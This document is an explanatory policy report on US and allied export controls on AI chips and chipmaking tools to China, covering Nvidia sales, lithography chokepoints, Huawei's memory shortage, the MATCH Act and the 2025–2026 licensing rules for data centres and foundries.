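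Smaller suppliers had no comparable boom to compensate them. A 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Matteo Crosignani and three other economists examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to what the economists would otherwise have expected. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. They also borrowed less from banks, became less profitable and employed fewer people. They often dropped unrestricted Chinese customers too, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with new customers in the United States or friendly countries.

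The $130 billion is a loss of market value over a few weeks, so it reflects investors' fears and cannot be compared directly with a year's lost sales. The study also covers controls on Chinese companies in general, many of them imposed before October 2022, so it cannot isolate the effect of the AI chip rules. But it shows that harm can spread to trade the government never restricted.

In 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete break with China and cut research by about a quarter. This is a useful warning about sector-wide controls, but the AI chip rules leave most of the chip trade open. The link between sales and research also looks weak in Nvidia's case so far. In the quarter when it wrote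 off the H20s, its research spending was 47 percent higher than a year earlier.

### Dependence on Nvidia's software

Huang argues that selling chips to China strengthens the United States. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia chips using CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made code that runs only on the company's hardware. Moving to a Huawei chip means adapting that software, finding new errors and often accepting slower performance until engineers have tuned it. As long as Chinese developers use CUDA, Huawei misses out on their purchases and on the bug reports and shared code that would make its own software easier to use.

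On this view, a ban forces those developers to do the work of switching. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers a ban would push China to build up its own industry. He had said earlier that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition also strengthens them abroad. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services firm Gavekal, compared selling chips to China to a drug dealer's strategy, in which Nvidia gets China hooked and the United States then has power over it.

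Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks China will never become dependent on American chips. He wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, that this will take many years, and that selling it chips in the meantime gives it "a big boost". Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia would earn revenue from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

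The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or chips. An H200 sold to Alibaba may replace a Huawei processor if Huawei has unsold stock, but if Huawei can sell everything it makes, Alibaba will buy both, and the H200 adds to China's computing power. The evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of chips. By the end of October, an H200 server cost about three times as much in mainland China as a year earlier, and the internet companies were ordering millions of weaker graphics cards. Restricted supply would raise Nvidia's prices even if Huawei had chips to spare, but buyers would be unlikely to pay three times as much if they had a good substitute.

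Beijing's behaviour further weakens Huang's argument. Chinese officials reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run models on Chinese chips. This gives Huawei a protected market where switching to its chips is easier, because running a model requires less specialised software than training one. Such quotas let Beijing gain computing power while limiting its dependence on US chips. Sacks conceded much of this within days of the H200 decision, saying that China had figured out the US strategy and was rejecting the chips.

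Huang's argument is stronger if sales stop entirely. Chinese developers have a reason to keep writing for CUDA, because they use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier or rent abroad, and because foreign customers run Chinese models on Nvidia hardware. That reason weakens as the older chips wear out. Developers who have left CUDA may then stay away, as some buyers of American satellite parts did.

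The leverage is also useful only if China still needs what Washington threatens to withdraw. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the H20 went from unrestricted to restricted to licensed, while the H200 went from restricted to licensed before Nvidia withdrew it. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years therefore has good reason to pay for a second set of software, even if it would rather buy Nvidia's chips.

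## Controls on chipmaking equipment for China since 2019

The United States and its allies have restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips because a Chinese company that buys a lithography machine can use it to print processors for years. Since 2019, the Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell its most advanced type of machine to anyone in China. The US Commerce Department has restricted sales to particular Chinese firms and factories. A bill before Congress in December 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would ban sales of a wider range of tools to the whole country.

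### Why EUV machines are a chokepoint

Inside an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost all materials, including glass and air, absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in Washington says a machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. ASML depends on specialised German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, so a Chinese rival would have to match their work as well as ASML's.

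ASML nearly sold one of these machines to China. It contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale directly, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

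This control has been unusually easy to enforce because one company makes the machines, one government licenses their export, and they are too large to smuggle in luggage. No other country can supply a substitute, so the relevant prices in Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim's formula rise without limit.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. A rougher measure gives about eight years, because China's most advanced process is in the 7-nanometre class, which TSMC began producing in 2018, as AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips. Some of that gap would exist even if China could buy EUV machines, because a factory needs years to learn to use them.

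### Printing fine lines with older machines

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Engineers can lower the factor k by improving the process, but not below 0.25. Immersion machines, the best kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.27, they print lines about 39 nanometres wide (0.27 × 193 / 1.35). An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 prints lines about 11 nanometres wide (0.27 × 13.5 / 0.33).

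Lines 39 nanometres wide, with equal gaps, repeat about every 78 nanometres. The tightest wires on a 7-nanometre chip repeat roughly every 40 nanometres ("7-nanometre" is a marketing name, not a measurement). A factory can reach that spacing by printing half of the lines and then the other half in the gaps, but finer chips need further passes.

Each lithography pass has to align with the previous one to within a nanometre or two. *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, contrasts an early Nikon DUV design, which could misplace a layer by 100 nanometres, with ASML's NXT:2100i from 2022, which is accurate to 1.5 nanometres. Both are DUV machines, so a government that restricts DUV has to decide which models to cover.

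SMIC uses repeated exposure to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders put its yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, according to a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times. Halving the yield doubles the manufacturing cost of each good chip, before counting the extra exposure steps. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend, Huawei's AI processor, takes about eight months from bare wafer to packaged chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC needs about three months for a similar process.

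Beijing can afford to subsidise expensive chips, so these penalties do more to limit how many chips SMIC can make than to stop production. Shrinking the chips further is harder. David Dai of the broker Bernstein believes that Chinese chipmakers cannot do so with their current tools. Others think the best DUV machines could reach the 5-nanometre class, though at still greater cost.

The Dutch government has responded by extending its controls to less advanced machines. In 2023 it extended licensing to ASML's best immersion models, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i (Tom's Hardware, *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*). In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States. Chinese factories can still obtain a version of the 1980i, which they can use to expand 7-nanometre production.

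### Lists of firms and factories

The United States began by restricting individual firms. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In 2020 it also used the foreign direct product rule to stop foundries abroad from making Huawei's chips with American tools, so Huawei lost access to TSMC. Officials treated SMIC more leniently, presuming denial of export licences only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres and below. Few tools besides EUV machines fit that description, because factories use most of the same equipment to make older chips.

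The October 2022 rule required American suppliers to get a licence before sending even unlisted goods to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. Its restriction on US persons also kept American engineers from helping at those plants. Plants making older chips faced fewer restrictions.

Such rules depend on knowing who will use a machine, and where. A customs officer can read a model number but cannot easily tell whether a new company in Shenzhen belongs to Huawei. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese firms buy tools for older factories and later move them to advanced ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). The Commerce Department issued a rule covering affiliates of listed companies, but in 2025 President Trump agreed to suspend it for a year.

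Much of the trade shifted to buyers the controls did not name. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the leading toolmakers by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese companies were aggressively buying immersion DUV machines that only specific firms were barred from acquiring. The share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned enterprises more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

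### The memory control and Huawei's output

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. The rule covers memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, which included every generation of HBM then in production. It also applies to memory made abroad with American technology, including memory from the South Korean producers.

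Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would supply about 1.4 million of these processors if it were used for nothing else.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because a 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

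| Producer and product | Period | Estimate | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend processors | 2024 | 507,000 shipped | SemiAnalysis |
| Huawei, Ascend processors | 2025 | About 300,000 of the 910C, or 805,000 of all models | Bloomberg's sources; SemiAnalysis |
| Huawei, Ascend processors | 2026 | 600,000 of the 910C, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole range | Huawei's plan, from Bloomberg's sources |
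| SMIC, wafers at 7 nanometres and below | End of 2025 | 45,000 a month | SemiAnalysis, described as conservative |
| SMIC, the same wafers | 2026 and 2027 | 60,000 and 80,000 a month | SemiAnalysis forecast |
| CXMT, the HBM3 generation of memory | 2026 | Samples, with mass production unlikely that year | Industry insiders |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 overstate what China could make itself. Despite the controls, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC and used them in many of these processors. SemiAnalysis expected that supply to run out within nine months.

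SMIC seems to have enough capacity to replace them. At 80 dies per wafer and a 40 percent yield, 1.6 million dies would take 50,000 wafers, which is less than a month of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, according to one firm's estimates. SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips on those lines. But even if the capacity estimates are several times too high, SMIC could make more AI dies than Huawei plans to use.

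The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after using stockpiled and smuggled HBM. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, was still testing HBM3 while foreign producers moved on to HBM4. Huawei has announced its own memory, developed with CXMT, but it is uncertain how much CXMT can produce. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030, so this control may slow Huawei for about five years.

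### The case for restricting tools before chips

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, argued that the United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking tools more tightly than chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made nearly all the tools that China could not replace, so those three governments could control them. Tools are also large, few in number and dependent on their makers for maintenance, while chips are small and easy to smuggle.

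CSET's researchers wanted most sales of advanced chips to China to continue, with refusals mainly for military users and for abuses such as mass surveillance. Chinese companies would then depend on foreign chips, and the income would pay for research outside China. Huang makes a similar argument about dependence, but CSET also answers the objection that China will build its own industry anyway. It argues that China could not easily stop buying foreign chips if it could not buy the tools to make its own.

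Governments did not follow this advice closely. In 2022 Washington restricted sales of the best chips to all of China, but China could still buy most immersion DUV machines, which CSET's researchers had wanted to restrict along with EUV. Chinese firms accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese firms now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The two big memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). These purchases make restricting DUV machines now much less useful, but they don't refute CSET's argument, because its researchers had wanted to restrict the machines the firms were buying.

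Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese tools for etching and for depositing films are at or near the level that advanced chips require. Withholding foreign tools of these kinds may mostly give Chinese suppliers more customers.

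Lithography has been much harder for China. CSET reported in July 2025 that the country had made little progress in it in five years, according to *China Faces ‘Critical Chokepoint’ in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025). A year later, the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making immersion DUV machines in small numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 130 a year that ASML makes. China has also reportedly built an EUV prototype by reverse-engineering older ASML equipment, but the prototype has not produced chips (TrendForce, 2025).

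China wanted to make its own chipmaking tools before the controls began. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* recounts that the Made in China 2025 programme, which Beijing launched in 2015, called for domestic immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first target despite heavy state support. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese tools, but engineers still had to make them work. CSET's argument has therefore held up well for lithography and poorly for the tools that China was closer to mastering.

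### Limits on factories and investment

Two controls on companies and investors outside China supplement the export rules. Companies that accept CHIPS Act subsidies must agree not to expand advanced chip production in China by more than a small amount for ten years. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred American investors from financing Chinese firms that develop advanced chips or some of the tools for making them. Neither control stops SMIC from raising money from the Chinese state.

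### What the MATCH Act would restrict

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, would combine all three ways of defining the scope of controls. It would give officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. A tool would belong on the list if China and other "countries of concern" cannot make enough of a comparable product to meet 75 percent of their demand. A product would count as comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's product.

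This is an unusually exact test of foreign availability. But it measures availability as of the day the bill becomes law, and the introduced text seems to give officials no way to remove a tool once China learns to make it. The computer thresholds of the 1990s also caused trouble when they fell behind the market.

The bill names some tools, including all immersion DUV machines and the equipment that makes the vertical connections through silicon that HBM needs. Officials would refuse licences to send these tools anywhere in China except to existing factories owned by companies from elsewhere, an exception that would protect South Korean and Taiwanese plants. The House later dropped cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, from its list of outright bans.

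Tighter rules would apply to "covered facilities", meaning Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC or the foundry Hua Hong, and all Chinese makers of chip tools. The term would also cover affiliates of these firms and companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with any of them. Officials would no longer have to establish which subsidiary was buying a machine or whether it would stay in an older factory.

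The United States would first try to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt equivalent controls. The Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself if a government had not done so within 150 days and officials certified that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security. The department would claim authority over any foreign machine with any American content, much as the satellite rules did.

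Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps towards its own controls. They would also have to report how they were preventing stockpiling, a serious risk of announcing a deadline. ASML sold 45 immersion machines worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so 240 days would give Chinese buyers time to add to their reserves unless the allies restricted sales sooner.

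The bill's Republican and Democratic sponsors believe that targeted lists have failed. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV lithography easier to control than any other bottleneck in Chinese AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, recommend similar measures: judging machines by what they can produce instead of what buyers declare, refusing licences for the whole country, and restricting maintenance.

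Supporters also want to limit the president's discretion. The government has not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, and it has repeatedly reversed its decisions on Nvidia chips. A law would prevent a future administration from trading away the equipment controls. Amuse on X objects that presidential discretion is useful in bargaining, since Pompeo stopped the EUV sale without such a law. But Pompeo had to persuade a government to block the sale of one machine, whereas the bill's sponsors want allies to give up an established trade worth billions of dollars a year.

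### Servicing the machines already in China

Because Chinese factories have so many DUV machines, the bill's immediate effect would depend mostly on maintenance. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service it. Their engineers work there full time, replacing parts, calibrating machines and updating software. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote help, training and advice on good maintenance practice. Including training and advice follows the reasoning of the Bucy Report, which ranked teaching far above product sales as a way of transferring technology.

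Estimates differ on what would happen without this help. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working within a year, while IO+ reports that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action expects Huawei's machines to become obsolete within a few years.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their service engineers in China, and Chinese chipmakers could employ the same people at higher salaries. Parts would be a bigger problem. DUV machines periodically need new lasers, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and it is unclear from the bill whether those companies could keep supplying them. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might provide a substitute. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, thinks Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from their data.

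In 2022 the United States barred Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing advanced Chinese factories, yet SMIC's advanced capacity has grown since. Chinese factories could replace some of that help with Japanese tools and engineers, and ASML kept supporting the machines that are hardest to maintain. This suggests that a ban that also covered ASML and Tokyo Electron would hurt more than the American one did, though it would probably reduce output gradually instead of shutting factories down.

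### The allies' objections

The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American territory unacceptable and says the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. On 30 November 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that there was no leakage from European controls. France's trade minister warned that the EU would respond if the law harmed European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

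Šefčovič's claim about leakage covers only breaches of the existing rules. Chinese companies bought most of their DUV machines legally, so European authorities could enforce every rule and still leave the gap that Congress wants to close. The complaint about sovereignty is stronger, because the Dutch have tightened their controls several times at American request, and a threat to override them may make them less willing to cooperate next time, as European governments were after the pipeline dispute of 1982.

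ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. ASML also has a lot of money at stake. Articles often mix two measures of its dependence on China. Equipment sales, also called system sales, cover only machines, while total sales include maintenance and upgrades. The figures below come from the Hindustan Times, TechPowerUp, Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

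| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Equipment sales |
| 2023 | 26.3% | Total sales |
| 2024 | 40% | Equipment sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total sales |
| January to September 2026 | 19% | Total sales |
| July to September 2026 | 23% | Equipment sales |
| All of 2026, company forecast | About 20% | Total sales |

IO+ reports that China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's total revenue in 2025, but that figure is probably China's share of ASML's equipment sales. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does.

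IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's yearly sales are at risk. Servicing is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion of that. Dassen has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or about $7 billion based on the company's 2026 forecast. That is several times the usual estimate for servicing, so he was probably also counting machines that Chinese customers would no longer buy.

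ASML could make up for some of the loss, because it expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028. But its Chinese income has helped fund research, and customers elsewhere may need fewer of the older models. Chipmakers outside China might gain from weaker competition, but their customers would pay more. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more. Beijing may also retaliate. Under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties.

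### The bill in December 2026

Congressional leaders have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, together with two bills on AI chips. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final defence bill nor voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 60 years, so the MATCH Act is now likely to become law.

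The negotiators softened the part on servicing so that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines, instead of being banned from doing so. This helps the toolmakers and gives the administration back some of the discretion that the sponsors wanted to remove. If officials approve most applications, Chinese factories could keep their existing DUV machines running for years. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

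## Worldwide licensing of AI chips and foundries, 2025–2026

A ban on selling AI chips to China does not stop a company in Malaysia from buying them and smuggling them into China, or from renting them to Chinese customers. The United States has tried two ways to prevent this. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the number that most countries could import. The Trump administration refused to enforce it, and in November 2026 replaced it with a rule whose requirements depend mainly on who uses a data centre.

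The United States had already extended licensing beyond China in October 2023, when it began requiring licences to export advanced chips to 43 countries, partly to stop resale through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The 43 countries did not include Malaysia or Singapore.

### Caps for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could import chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to the Allies' rationing of neutral countries' imports in the First World War, which was meant to leave those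 countries little to resell to Germany.

The table converts the rule's main quantities into numbers of H100 or H200 chips, each with a TPP of 15,824. The quantities come from Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

| Provision | TPP | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for a middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
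| The same cap if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | Up to about 100,000 |
| Order from a partner country that the US government had to hear about in advance | More than 253 million | More than about 16,000 |
| Yearly purchases by one middle-tier buyer without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Companies could apply for a special status that exempted them from the cap. A middle-tier company that met American security standards could import more than six times its country's allowance. A cloud company from a partner country could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. American companies with this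 status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without training it themselves. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, even if the training took place abroad on American chips. The rule exempted models whose developers had published the weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one. Restricting those would have achieved little, because anyone could download an equivalent.

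### Objections and the case for caps

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland therefore faced a cap that Germany did not, although both belong to the same single market. The European Commission complained publicly. Nvidia and Oracle also opposed the rule, arguing that it would burden ordinary commercial sales and push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. In a middle-tier country, companies without special status would have had to race for the same quota.

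Supporters wanted most of the world's AI computing power to stay in the United States and allied countries, and hoped the promise of more chips would persuade other countries to improve their security. Anthropic supported the rule but wanted a lower limit on unlicensed purchases, because smugglers could split a large order among several small buyers.

A cap also limits smuggling when inspections fail, since nobody can divert more chips from a country than it has imported. The Center for a New American Security's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That is nearly three times what a middle-tier country could have imported over three years under its basic cap.

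The companies' warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The complaint about fairness was harder to answer, because the cap applied to Poland whether or not any chips had leaked from there, and so restricted a friendly country that was not the policy's target.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce it. President Trump was visiting the Middle East at the time, and American companies were promising large new AI projects there, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The bureau left the older licence requirements in place and issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere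 could break American law, and that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It proposed no replacement for the rule, so exporters could keep shipping chips to most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore without a licence for another 18 months.

### The threshold for rented computing power

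The replacement rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out chips. Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and the Commerce Department has been investigating it since 2024 over possible breaches of export law. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually, states that the Treasury and the National Security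 Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it supplies, or will supply, a lot of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or

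12,000,000 / 15,824 = 758 chips

of the H100 or H200 class, which would fill about 95 ordinary servers. Only the computing power that restricted companies use counts towards the threshold. A data centre with 100,000 chips therefore stays below it if its Chinese customers use only 500.

For training, 758 chips are very few. At 16-bit precision they can perform at most 750,000 trillion operations a second (12,000,000 / 16). Even at that speed, which real training runs never achieve, they would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The new rule therefore also covers much smaller projects, including commercial services that only run finished models.

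The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among them. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. These separate groups of chips would be nearly useless for training one large model, but they would work well for answering users' questions, which each group can do on its own.

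The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Those already doing so must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer.

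Officials will judge these applications case by case, even when a supplier wants to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a foreign data centre to a Chinese company. The policy on purchases is stricter, with a presumption of denial if the Chinese company wants to own the same chips there.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so the exemption depends on what customers and operators report.

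### The duty to know a data centre's customers

Before a sale, exporters must find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew about a restricted use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes this more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before selling.

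The duty extends to customers of customers. A Singaporean company that rents chips from an operator to train a model for a Chinese company counts as supplying that Chinese company. The operator may know its own tenant well without knowing who ordered the model. Some operators may find it simpler to refuse all Chinese business, much as American suppliers often dropped unrestricted Chinese customers after earlier controls.

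The bureau also reinterpreted an older rule that requires a licence for chips supplied "for" a Chinese company. It now says the rule has always covered sales to a data centre where a Chinese company has remote use of more than half of the computing power. It adds that exporters who had read the rule more narrowly should report their own violations. In the bureau's view, some rental arrangements that companies thought were legal may therefore have been breaches all along.

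### Licences for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Emirates

Apart from the test for data centres, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to nearly any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau believes chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Officials will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on each shipment. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, but it still needs a licence if it rents too much computing power to Chinese companies.

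Exporters had needed licences for most of the Gulf long before November, though Holland & Knight also list the UAE as a new destination. The rule preserves favourable terms that the UAE received in July 2026. Officials presume approval for most chips going there, and shipments need no licence if the recipient and all users are on a pre-approved list.

### Who may have chips made

Chips can also reach a restricted company straight from the foundry. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei after the United States tightened its rules in 2020. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend processors and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC cut off Sophgo, and the United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, but by then Huawei already had a large stockpile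 of TSMC dies.

A foundry sees a chip's layout but relies largely on the designer to know what the chip is for and who will buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, reversed the burden of proof, so the government now presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. It can do so if officials have approved the designer or the designer has temporary "authorised" status. It can also rely on its own statement, or one from an approved packaging company, about the finished chip's characteristics, such as the number of transistors.

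The November 2026 rule removes that last option for designers from the countries already subject to licensing and from the five new ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires a licence to ship a data-centre chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Only designers from Taiwan and certain countries close to the United States can be authorised. Israel is not one of them, so Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption. Others have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had moved that deadline from April. After that, applicants can count as authorised for 180 days.

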